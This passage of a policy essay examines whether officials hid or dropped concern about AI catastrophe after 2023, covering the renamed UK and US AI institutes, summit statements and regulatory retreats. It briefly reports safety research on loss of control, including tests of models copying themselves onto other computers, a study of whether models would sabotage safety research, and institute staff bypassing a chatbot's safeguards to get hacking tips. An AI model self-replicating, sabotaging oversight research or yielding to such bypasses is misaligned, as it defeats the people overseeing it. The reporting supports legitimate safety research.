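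Morgan Reed, who represented small app developers at the hearing, gave an example of how this might work. Some people had proposed a federal agency to license large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Reed said it would be no surprise if the companies that obtained licences were those worth trillions of dollars. His association wrote in its testimony that the risks of AI were "not fundamentally new" and that the government should intervene only where there was a substantial risk of concrete harm. It compared AI to the combustion engine, for which Congress had never created a single regulator.

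The venture capitalist Martin Casado took the argument further in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. He said one of the greatest dangers to Americans was that bad policy might let a few large corporations dictate the future of AI. He preferred open-source models because outsiders could inspect them and find their faults quickly. Someone who believes this would expect a strict safety regime to make the world less safe.

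Some sceptics also suspected that AI regulation had a political motive. Schmitt feared that the Biden administration was using it as a covert way to silence opponents, and objected to the communications regulator's proposal on AI in political advertising. While his party was still in the minority, Cruz accused big technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together to give regulators power over AI, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. MIRI recounts that early in 2025 he asked Elon Musk on his podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and seemed rather dismissive of the idea.

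Soares would like more politicians to share his fears, so it would have suited him to think that Cruz and Vance were secretly worried. He nonetheless took them at their word when they objected to regulation.

The sceptics had a good point about motives and costs but were less persuasive about the danger itself. A law against mail fraud can punish a fraudster and perhaps compensate the victims, but a law against mass murder is of little use after someone has released a pathogen. Casado also claimed that the industry had recently solved the problem of explaining what AI models do. Trump's Action Plan evidently treated that problem as unsolved, since it called for the government to fund research on it.

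None of this proves that officials who supported AI safety in 2023 were pretending. The evidence against the companies is stronger. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, by the AI Now Institute's account, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute concludes that the consensus on guardrails had been superficial. Its staff distrusted the industry's warnings, as Cruz did, although they want more regulation and he wants less. Even so, Altman could have believed his warnings and still disliked that particular rule, and we can infer little from his motives about those of a British or Japanese diplomat.

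The weakness of governments' commitments is somewhat more relevant. Most were voluntary, and companies helped set the tests that the safety institutes used. Officials who truly expected a catastrophe might have demanded more. But they may also have been unsure how large the danger was, lacked the votes for a law, or needed the companies' expertise to run any tests.

Officials would have had reason to feign concern in 2023 only if they were under pressure to show it. A speech by Vice President Kamala Harris suggests that this pressure was limited, at least in Washington. Speaking in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, she called the existential threats profound, then turned to harms that AI was already causing. She asked whether it was "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. If the American vice president could change the subject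 that week without suffering for it, officials who doubted the threat had less need to pretend than the theory implies. Republican politicians had even less need, and by the end of that year Trump was telling crowds that he would cancel Biden's order.

The pressure could have been greater for a junior official in the British government, which had made AI safety a point of national pride. If such officials were pretending, some of them would probably have said so once it was safe, as Sunstein's acquaintances did about diversity programmes. There is no well-known confession of this kind from anyone who worked on the Bletchley text. One might still appear, but by 2025 it would have been weaker evidence. Sunstein compares social disapproval to a tax on honesty, and says the tax can turn into a subsidy. An official who announced in 2025 that he had always found AI safety silly could expect a warm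 welcome in Washington, whether or not it was true.

### A governor who signed with doubts

Jared Polis was governor of Colorado throughout this period, so an election can't explain why he signed the state's AI law in May 2024 and backed a federal moratorium a year later. Those two decisions alone would suggest that he had changed his mind or given in to pressure.

But Polis had objected to the law on the day he signed it. He wrote to Colorado's legislators that he was signing with reservations because he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry. He asked them to improve the law before it took effect, and said he would prefer a national approach to a patchwork of state rules. Trump had not yet won the election, and Polis, a Democrat, had no need to please him.

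Polis's support for a moratorium in 2025 therefore continued an argument he had already made, though the House's version came without the national rules he had asked for. Neither decision looks much like preference falsification, because he hadn't hidden his doubts in 2024 and the cause he took up in 2025 was unpopular among his fellow Democrats, whose senators voted to remove the moratorium.

His signature on the law did suggest more enthusiasm than he felt. Officials often approve measures they only half support because the measure is popular, rejecting it would start a fight, or they hope to fix it later. Many of the governments that endorsed the Bletchley declaration may have only half supported it too. If so, their later silence would reflect a lukewarm commitment that nobody had bothered to renew, and they would not have been hiding their views either when they signed or when they fell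 silent.

Polis's case shows little more than that. The Colorado law is mainly meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, so he could dislike it and still greatly fear losing control of AI. His case is useful mainly as a warning about method, because the reservations that explain his later decision were in a letter, and a list of laws and votes would have missed them.

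### Officials who had never heard the argument

Many officials may have had no opinion about catastrophic risk, though all these explanations assume they did. The director of the French think tank who refused to sign the vague joint submission estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums don't know even the basics of the argument. In the director's experience, a first meeting with a senior policymaker typically starts below that level. Some people in charge of AI for their governments did not know what a jailbreak is (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules).

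A person who has never considered whether people could lose control of AI can't be hiding a fear of it, and can stop mentioning the risk without changing their mind. A diplomat might have approved the words about catastrophic harm in 2023 because the British hosts had drafted them and everyone else was signing. The same diplomat could also have approved the text about development that the Indian hosts drafted in 2026.

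One reason for such ignorance may be whom officials meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them, civil society in 12 and academics in one. Companies can warn about catastrophe too, and several did that year. But an official who hears mostly from firms with products to sell may learn much more about compliance costs than about loss of control.

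The estimate of a third is the impression of one director, whose organisation exists to explain these dangers to policymakers. It also dates from 2026, when many of the officials who had worked on the 2023 texts had moved on. Officials who agree to meet a think tank on AI risk may be better informed than their colleagues, in which case the true share would be higher. But the director may also sometimes mistake a polite lack of interest for ignorance. The director admits that some officials had heard the argument and rejected it.

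Legislators seem to know more. The director counted 40 current members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by mid-2026. That is about 7 per cent of Congress, up from a handful of members in early 2023. The other 93 per cent can't all have been hiding concern, since some had surely never thought about the issue and others had thought about it but had more pressing business.

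Ignorance can't explain how the best-informed people acted. They included the people who wrote the Bletchley declaration's passages on biotechnology and loss of control, and those at the British and American institutes who designed the tests for dangerous capabilities. Vance had also read *AI 2027* by May 2025. If any officials hid a concern in 2025, they were probably among these relatively few people, and we could learn nothing about them from what the other signatories believed.

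## The case that the institutes changed their names and kept their work

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". In June the American government also removed "safety" from its institute's name but kept most of the institute's tasks. If both governments continued the same work, the name changes are poor evidence that officials had lost their concern or begun to hide it.

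### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle said the institute would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

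Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the institute, said in the same press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". That was only partly true. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, had also asked it to study bias and misinformation, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the institute had invited grant applications on such subjects. Kyle's promise that nothing would change is hard to reconcile with his promise to leave out bias, unless the institute had done little work on bias before. Neither he nor Hogarth said how much it had done.

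The press release doesn't mention loss of control, although the institute had been studying whether AI systems could become autonomous. Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the possibility of "AI running amok", and asked Hogarth why. At that point, the omission looked like a promising example of hidden concern, because the British government had warned about loss of control at Bletchley and the minister responsible had just described the institute's work without mentioning it.

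### The letter to the science committee

Ten days later Kyle brought it up himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the government had to think about tomorrow's risks as well as today's. He said the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had warned that if people did not direct AI systems, risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them".

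Kyle said this publicly. He told Onwurah that he would put a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. He made the same point that day, in almost the same words, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

Kyle may have been adapting his message to his audience. The press release was about growth and national security, and announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A paragraph about AI escaping human control would have seemed out of place there. Onwurah's committee, which scrutinises Kyle's department, was likely to notice a gap in the institute's remit. Kyle may also have been responding to criticism, since journalists had asked about loss of control when he announced the new name.

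Fear of offending Washington is a less convincing explanation. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle said that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", and a few lines later he warned about losing control of the models themselves. He evidently thought he could flatter the Americans and raise that risk in the same document. He may have expected nobody in Washington to read it, since written statements rarely make the news, but the statement was public, so the most he had done to hide the subject was to leave it out of a press release ten days earlier.

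The letter also shows that British policy had kept developing. About five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. If he believed that, he had more reason to worry in 2025 than his predecessors had at Bletchley.

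### The British institute after the renaming

The institute published a research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after it changed its name. One of its three priorities was alignment and control, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what their designers intend, and control means overseeing them safely even if they don't.

The next day the AI Security Institute's alignment team explained its part of the agenda on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. The team was working on the problem of AI systems that might autonomously do great harm and were "not under human control". It planned to sketch the arguments needed to show that a system was safe, find the gaps in them, and turn those gaps into well-defined problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science. It added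 that no known technical safeguards were reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. Government employees published this under the institute's new name, and it is at least as blunt as anything in the Bletchley declaration.

In a separate post, the AI Security Institute listed "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" among the risks for which safeguards were falling behind, and advertised jobs for people to work on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped launch the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Greenberg reported him as saying that highly capable systems with the wrong aims "could act in ways beyond our ability to control, with profound global implications". The institute said that by February 2026 the project had chosen its first 60 grants and its total funding had reached £27 million. Some of that money came from partners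 outside the British government.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute released its first public survey of the most capable models, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its chapter on loss of control includes results from simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, a danger the G7 governments had named in their 2023 code of conduct. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the survey as the product of two years of testing, in areas including autonomous behaviour. So testing had begun well before the institute was renamed, and a government department was publicising results on loss of control at the end of the year in which governments had supposedly stopped talking about it.

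The institute also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four frontier models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. One of the four was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Companies still trusted the institute with unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for fear of cyber-attacks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Around the same time, its staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips.

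The AI Security Institute has no power to regulate, however, and The New York Times reports that companies don't tell its researchers how they train their best models. The institute itself claims "privileged access to their development approaches", so companies presumably share some of what they do. It keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can check only part of its work.

The AI Security Institute's resources grew too. An undated older page on its website mentions more than 30 technical staff, while a current page gives more than 100 and a budget of £66 million a year. A column in Mint, *AI oversight*, says that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025. In the budget of October 2026, ministers promised a further £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget gave £40 million to a new unit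 that will investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The 2025 funding is better evidence that the government was worried in 2025, because by October 2026 AI agents had broken into real organisations, and a government might have found the money then even if it had not been worried the year before.

The institute's leadership did move closer to the security services. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated". The institute's hiring and publications support his claim, which would be weak evidence by itself because directors tend to write such things at the end of the year.

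### Lutnick's announcement in June

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He was much more hostile to the old institute than Kyle had been in Britain. Besides complaining about censorship, he promised in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never been able to limit anyone, because companies worked with it voluntarily.

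CAISI kept most of the institute's work. It would make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and help write security guidelines. It would also remain industry's main contact in the government. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* compared the lists of tasks and judged CAISI's primary role "more or less the same". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* paid more attention to Lutnick's aims and described a "sharp ideological divergence" in the same announcement.

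His aims did bring new work. CAISI had to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also had to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards and assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems. An office that looked for dangers in AI would now also argue against some of the rules other countries might write to prevent them. An official could do both sincerely if she thought, as Vance did, that foreign regulation was the wrong remedy. But she would find it harder to tell a foreign colleague that American models worried her.

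Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not include loss of control. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a hacking task much more easily than they can demonstrate that some future model would resist being switched off, so an official who disliked the subject of loss of control could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude it. Lutnick did mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in AI systems made by adversaries.

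Lutnick may just have chosen familiar examples. Seven weeks later the White House used its Action Plan to call for research on controlling AI systems, so the subject was hardly forbidden. But he doesn't seem to have written anything like Kyle's letter, which makes the two renamings less alike than they first appear.

### CAISI's money, staff and silence

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, so its appropriation neither rose nor fell when it was renamed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff.

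Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July 2026 that it was testing models and doing research as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety a year after Lutnick removed "safety" from the office's name.

But CAISI had little influence and no stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It had learned that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer also found that when OpenAI and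 Anthropic documented the testing of their newest models, they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

These troubles came about a year after the renaming, so they are poor evidence of what Lutnick intended in June 2025. Burns seems to have lost his job because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The ban on publishing fits better with the idea that officials were hiding a concern, because the testing continued without the public seeing the results. But the administration imposed the ban, and CAISI's staff may have wanted to publish. The ban also came in 2026, when worry about AI was growing in Washington.

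Some evidence suggests that employees felt exposed. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), two former government officials would speak only anonymously to the Associated Press about the centre's new reporting line to the White House, to protect current staff from "repercussions". But the officials were worried about punishment for disclosing internal arrangements, which may have had nothing to do with how openly staff could discuss the dangers of AI.

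By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late September 2026 Trump had ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". As TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that the law already calls AI. Officials can therefore obey it without changing their views.

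The centre was also being reorganised that autumn, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the name. The administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

### What the institutes gave up

Critics of the British renaming mostly worried about what the institute would no longer study. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that it would stop studying bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change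 "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on how to check that AI systems are fit for use. He didn't say how much either cost or whether they would examine frontier models. Moving work on bias to another office could be a sensible division of labour or a way of neglecting it without saying so.

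Some research on society continued. In 2025 the institute published a study that found chatbots could sway people's political opinions, and it still lists human influence and the resilience of society among its subjects. Meyer was too pessimistic, then, when he wrote that it was no longer monitoring societal risks. But people who had mainly wanted the institute to expose discriminatory software did lose that work, and they would find Kyle's claim that the work hadn't changed rather unconvincing.

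Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was concerned about the security work itself. Governments were starting to use frontier models in defence, where attackers could exploit flaws in the models or extract secret training data. She feared that officials would approve such systems after superficial checks, and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The British government had announced its own institute's new name and agreement with Anthropic in one press release. If Khlaaf was right, an institute could keep testing and publishing while becoming less willing to report bad results. The British institute's reports since then describe safety gaps in every leading model it tested, which suggests that this hasn't happened, at least in public.

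### Belief and the budget

The institutes' continued work is strong evidence that some official concern remained in 2025. British officials approved large sums for their institute that year and let its staff publish on loss of control. The flat American budget is weaker evidence, because Congress may have renewed it out of habit, and an administration with no fear of catastrophe could still want to know whether Chinese models contained backdoors.

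But the work fits more than one account of what officials believed. A minister hiding a fear of catastrophe could sign the same budget as one who had always cared most about weapons and cyber-attacks. The work also doesn't show what other officials thought, since a diplomat negotiating a summit text might never have met anyone from the institute.

The theory of hidden concern explains little about the British institute itself. Its staff wrote openly about losing control of AI, their minister raised the risk in Parliament, and the government paid for research on it. A change of name fits this evidence much better, though the main exception is that the institute dropped its work on bias.

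The American case is less settled. The tasks Lutnick announced for CAISI did not include loss of control, but the centre kept a specialist in alignment on staff, and from June 2026 it could not publish its assessments. If staff at either institute were hiding their fears in 2025, they were more likely to be at CAISI.

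## Whether one government's retreat brought on the next

Within one week in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name, and the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on harm from AI. Each retreat may have made the next one easier. But the governments could also have reacted separately to the same events, or given way to pressure from Washington.

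The best evidence of a cascade would be an official who dropped the subject because her counterparts in several other countries had, but who would have kept talking about it if the Americans alone had stopped. There is no well-known case of this. The dates of the moves and the reasons governments gave are still useful, because a government can't have been following a move that came after its own.

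### Britain's refusal to sign

On the afternoon of 11 February, before the British government had explained itself, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) reported claims that Britain had followed the United States. American officials had reportedly objected to the wording, which apparently referred to "sustainable and inclusive AI". The prime minister's spokesman said only that Britain signed up to initiatives in its national interest.

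Three hours later Downing Street said the UK hadn't signed because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a spokesperson as saying "This isn't about the US". In July a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave the same explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the refusal, and placed a copy in Parliament's libraries (Twycross, 2025).

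If Downing Street was telling the truth, Britain refused to sign because the other governments had written too little about danger, which is the opposite of falling silent about it. The complaint was fair, because the only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was misinformation. Britain also signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it doesn't seem to have shared the reported American dislike of the word "sustainable".

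But a government that wanted more on security could have signed and said so. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement, and told the news site Context that the refusal reflected American priorities. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, including Britain's, and the British government was trying to stay on good terms with him. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reports that Politico found new wording on the British institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech.

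Nearly sixty countries signed, including France, Germany, Canada and Japan, so Britain wasn't following the majority when it declined, whatever its reason. If it followed any other government, it was only the United States.

Other countries may have followed Britain in turn. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several more countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the day. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are missing from the published list of signatories. This could have been a small cascade, in which each refusal made the next less conspicuous, or the four governments could each have separately wanted to avoid annoying Trump. The statement barely mentioned the dangers of AI, so refusing to sign it didn't mean giving up a chance to warn about them.

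### The missing British bill

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The planned bill would have required companies to give their models to the British institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. One aim was to calm fears that AI could threaten humanity.

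The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported on 24 February that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration. A Labour source said the government was reluctant to do anything that could make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

On the same day, Kyle told Parliament that the country could not afford to ignore risks from the models themselves. He had been blunter at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*, he said there that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems" would be catastrophic. The press release about the institute's new name left out loss of control, but Kyle talked about it that week in front of foreign ministers and generals. He kept voicing the concern while his government put off the law that would have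 addressed it.

The claim that ministers delayed the bill to please Trump comes from anonymous Labour sources, who may have been annoyed about the delay. Later articles add little. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, for example, relies on the same sources. Ministers would still have worried about driving away AI companies if America had had a different president, though probably less.

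The delay lasted much longer than the few months ministers first had in mind. According to City AM, the government had not even published a consultation a year after the election. The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, again contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

Twycross said in July 2025 that the government still intended to legislate, but that any law had to fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". This is the closest a British minister came to saying that Britain's actions depended on other countries'. If only one country regulates AI companies, they may move elsewhere, so each government has a reason to wait for the rest. Such waiting resembles the threshold model, in which people act once enough others have. But a government that waits because it fears losing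 business has no need to hide its worries about AI, so Kyle could describe the danger in public and still want other countries to legislate first.

### Brussels, Stockholm, Tokyo and Seoul

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew, would have made it easier for consumers to sue over harm from AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy chief, told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to reduce bureaucracy and boost competition, and denied that it had given in to Vance. Vance had warned against "onerous" rules only days before, as Tech Brew reported, which gives some reason to doubt her denial.

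However, according to Context, the EU dropped the directive after intense industry lobbying, together with draft rules on technology patents and on privacy in messaging apps. Neither of those drafts had much to do with the dangers of AI, and the Commission is unlikely to have assembled this package in the few days after a speech. Kraus adds that France had questioned the liability directive well before Trump's election. European officials' worry about their economies explains the withdrawal better than fear of talking about AI safety. An official could also be afraid of engineered pathogens and still think the directive was a clumsy way to compensate consumers.

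In the first half of 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the EU later postponed some of the Act's duties. Sweden's call could well have helped other governments ask for a delay, because EU countries legislate together and a public request from one prime minister makes it easier for another to follow. Showing that this happened would require other leaders citing Sweden, or minutes of a meeting where its call changed the discussion. But by August 2025 the Trump administration was also lobbying against the Act's implementation, according to Kraus, and European companies had their own reasons to want more time.

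The new Japanese and South Korean laws are even weaker examples, because a law can be friendlier to innovation than Europe's and still be stricter than what the country had before. Neither law is good evidence that officials had stopped voicing fears about AI, let alone that they stopped because other governments had.

### France moved first

France changed its policy on AI regulation more than a year before the Paris summit. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing the Act's proposed rules for them. In a joint paper, the three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

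In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and France had gained an AI company worth protecting, the start-up Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. According to Kraus, O warned that year, a year before Trump's 2024 election, that the Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply with. Macron had supported start-ups since his election in 2017, so he may have needed little persuading.

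The French reversal did not set off a general retreat either. The Seoul summit and the international network of safety institutes both came after it, and France joined the network. For a year, the situation resembled the first row in the example of the ten officials, where one person stops and the others carry on.

France's example may have mattered later, once Trump's election had made talk of safety riskier for everybody. In the model, a government that ignores one quiet neighbour in 2023 may follow it in 2025 because its threshold has fallen. This is hard to rule out, but by then France was no longer a clear example of silence, because Macron was publicly defending regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward", he said at the Paris summit, according to the BBC. The German broadcaster DW reported that he argued for both less red tape and trustworthy AI in his closing address,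 after Vance had left.

France had signed the Bletchley declaration in the same season that it opposed binding rules for the most capable models. French officials evidently saw no contradiction in warning of catastrophe while protecting Mistral. Their reversal was about who should bear the cost of precautions, and they made it openly.

### Events that every government saw

Several events in the three weeks before the Paris summit may have been common causes of the retreats. On 19 January China announced an AI investment fund, which observers saw as a response to tighter American export controls on chips, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, the day Trump took office, and on 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a huge private plan to build data centres in the United States.

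A minister in any capital could have read this news and concluded that her country was falling behind, without first seeing another minister reach the same conclusion. Tech Brew found that DeepSeek had turned world leaders' attention towards competition with China. In Washington, members of both parties wanted to stay ahead. A week before Vance's speech, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission on China, as saying that everyone seemed to be heading for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the United States had to get there first.

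These events fit the timing of February 2025 well. They fit the British bill less well, because Computing reports that fear of the new American administration had repeatedly delayed it, and they came too late to explain France's retreat. Trump's election is harder to classify. Every government saw it as an outside event, but it also led to the retreat of the most important government in the group. An ally that reacted to it could therefore have been responding to a common cause, following the American example, or avoiding American punishment.

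### Yielding to a stronger state

Governments that taxed or regulated American technology companies faced a realistic prospect of punishment. A few days after his inauguration, Trump told the World Economic Forum that European fines on Apple, Google and Meta were "a form of taxation". Vance's complaints in Paris about European law also concerned large sums, since fines under the GDPR have reached $1.3 billion. In late February, Trump issued the order that described tariffs against digital services taxes and other foreign measures. Context reported that he also warned that his administration would scrutinise the EU's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. Two days later, House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan demanded that the EU's antitrust chief, Teresa Ribera, clarify how she enforced European rules on large technology companies.

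The pressure continued in the spring. Kraus reports that in March the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, published an annual list of foreign trade barriers that covered digital rules at greater length than the 2024 edition. Greer told a House hearing that the United States could not let discrimination undermine its "competitive advantage" in digital technology. Within six months of taking office, Trump had also imposed tariffs around the world, twice paused military support for Ukraine, and discussed annexing Canada and Greenland. A government with that much at stake might well drop a sentence about AI to avoid another dispute.

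Giving in to a threat from Washington would be different from following one's peers. In the model of the ten officials, such a threat raises b, the reward for silence that doesn't depend on one's peers. A government that gives in to the threat would do so even if every other government stood firm, and would start speaking again when the threat ended. A government that followed its peers into silence would stay quiet after the threat ended, until enough of them spoke up.

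Pressure can also start a cascade, in which each government that yields makes resistance more dangerous for the rest. If thirty governments defy Washington, it can't easily punish all of them, but once twenty have given in, the last ten are exposed. Evidence of this would be countries that held out at first and gave way only after similar countries had, with no new threat against them in between. None of the moves of 2025 clearly fits this pattern. Most look more like the run in which nine officials ignore each other and react only to the first.

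The G7's 2025 statement left out the dangers of AI, but this can also be explained without a cascade, since an American objection would have been enough to keep a warning out. Trump had also talked of annexing Canada, which hosted the summit.

American threats explain some policy changes better than they explain silence about AI safety, because Trump and Vance objected to taxes, fines and rules, not speeches. Kyle warned in Munich about loss of control over AI, without any known penalty.

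The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit with corporate members, came closest to saying that it had retreated because others had. In the week after the British and European announcements, it said that such shifts had pushed it to step back from policy advocacy, and that it would concentrate on tools to help its members manage risk without regulation. But its chairman, Manoj Saxena, kept warning about AI, telling Tech Brew that fear of missing out was driving companies to adopt it without proper safeguards.

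### Who kept talking

In a complete cascade, almost everyone stops voicing concern, but in 2025 many people still warned about AI, including some in the Trump administration's agencies. The White House budget office's two new memoranda on AI still required agencies to provide human oversight and manage risk when they used "high-impact AI", in language close to Biden's, according to the German Marshall Fund. The United States also stayed in the international network of institutes, though the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

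American states went further than the federal government. Under California's law on frontier models, SB-53, large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a nearly identical law, the RAISE Act, and legislators in seven more states introduced similar bills. Of the nine measures, Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. In June 2025 about 250 policymakers, split evenly between the parties, signed a letter against a federal ban on state AI rules, according to *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025).

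The German Marshall Fund finds that the later state bills borrow language from California's and New York's, which suggests that legislators were copying each other. If there was a chain among politicians in 2025, the best evidence for it is in the states, where the chain led to more regulation. But an advocacy group with a model bill could produce the same pattern, and passing a law that resembles California's doesn't show that a legislator had previously hidden her views.

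International work also continued, and it included more than the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The British and Canadian institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, several institutes tested models together, and the two main international standards bodies worked on guidance for "red teams", the people who attack a system to find its faults. Many of the governments that had approved the blander summit texts were involved in these efforts.

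Scientists may also have become more careful. When the International AI Safety Report's first update came out in October 2025, Connor Leahy, who campaigns against superintelligence, complained of a "complete absence" of discussion of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. But Leahy wants blunter warnings than most scientists would sign, and an update on recent developments needn't repeat the main report. His complaint is a good reason to compare the update with the main report, but it doesn't show that scientists became more careful.

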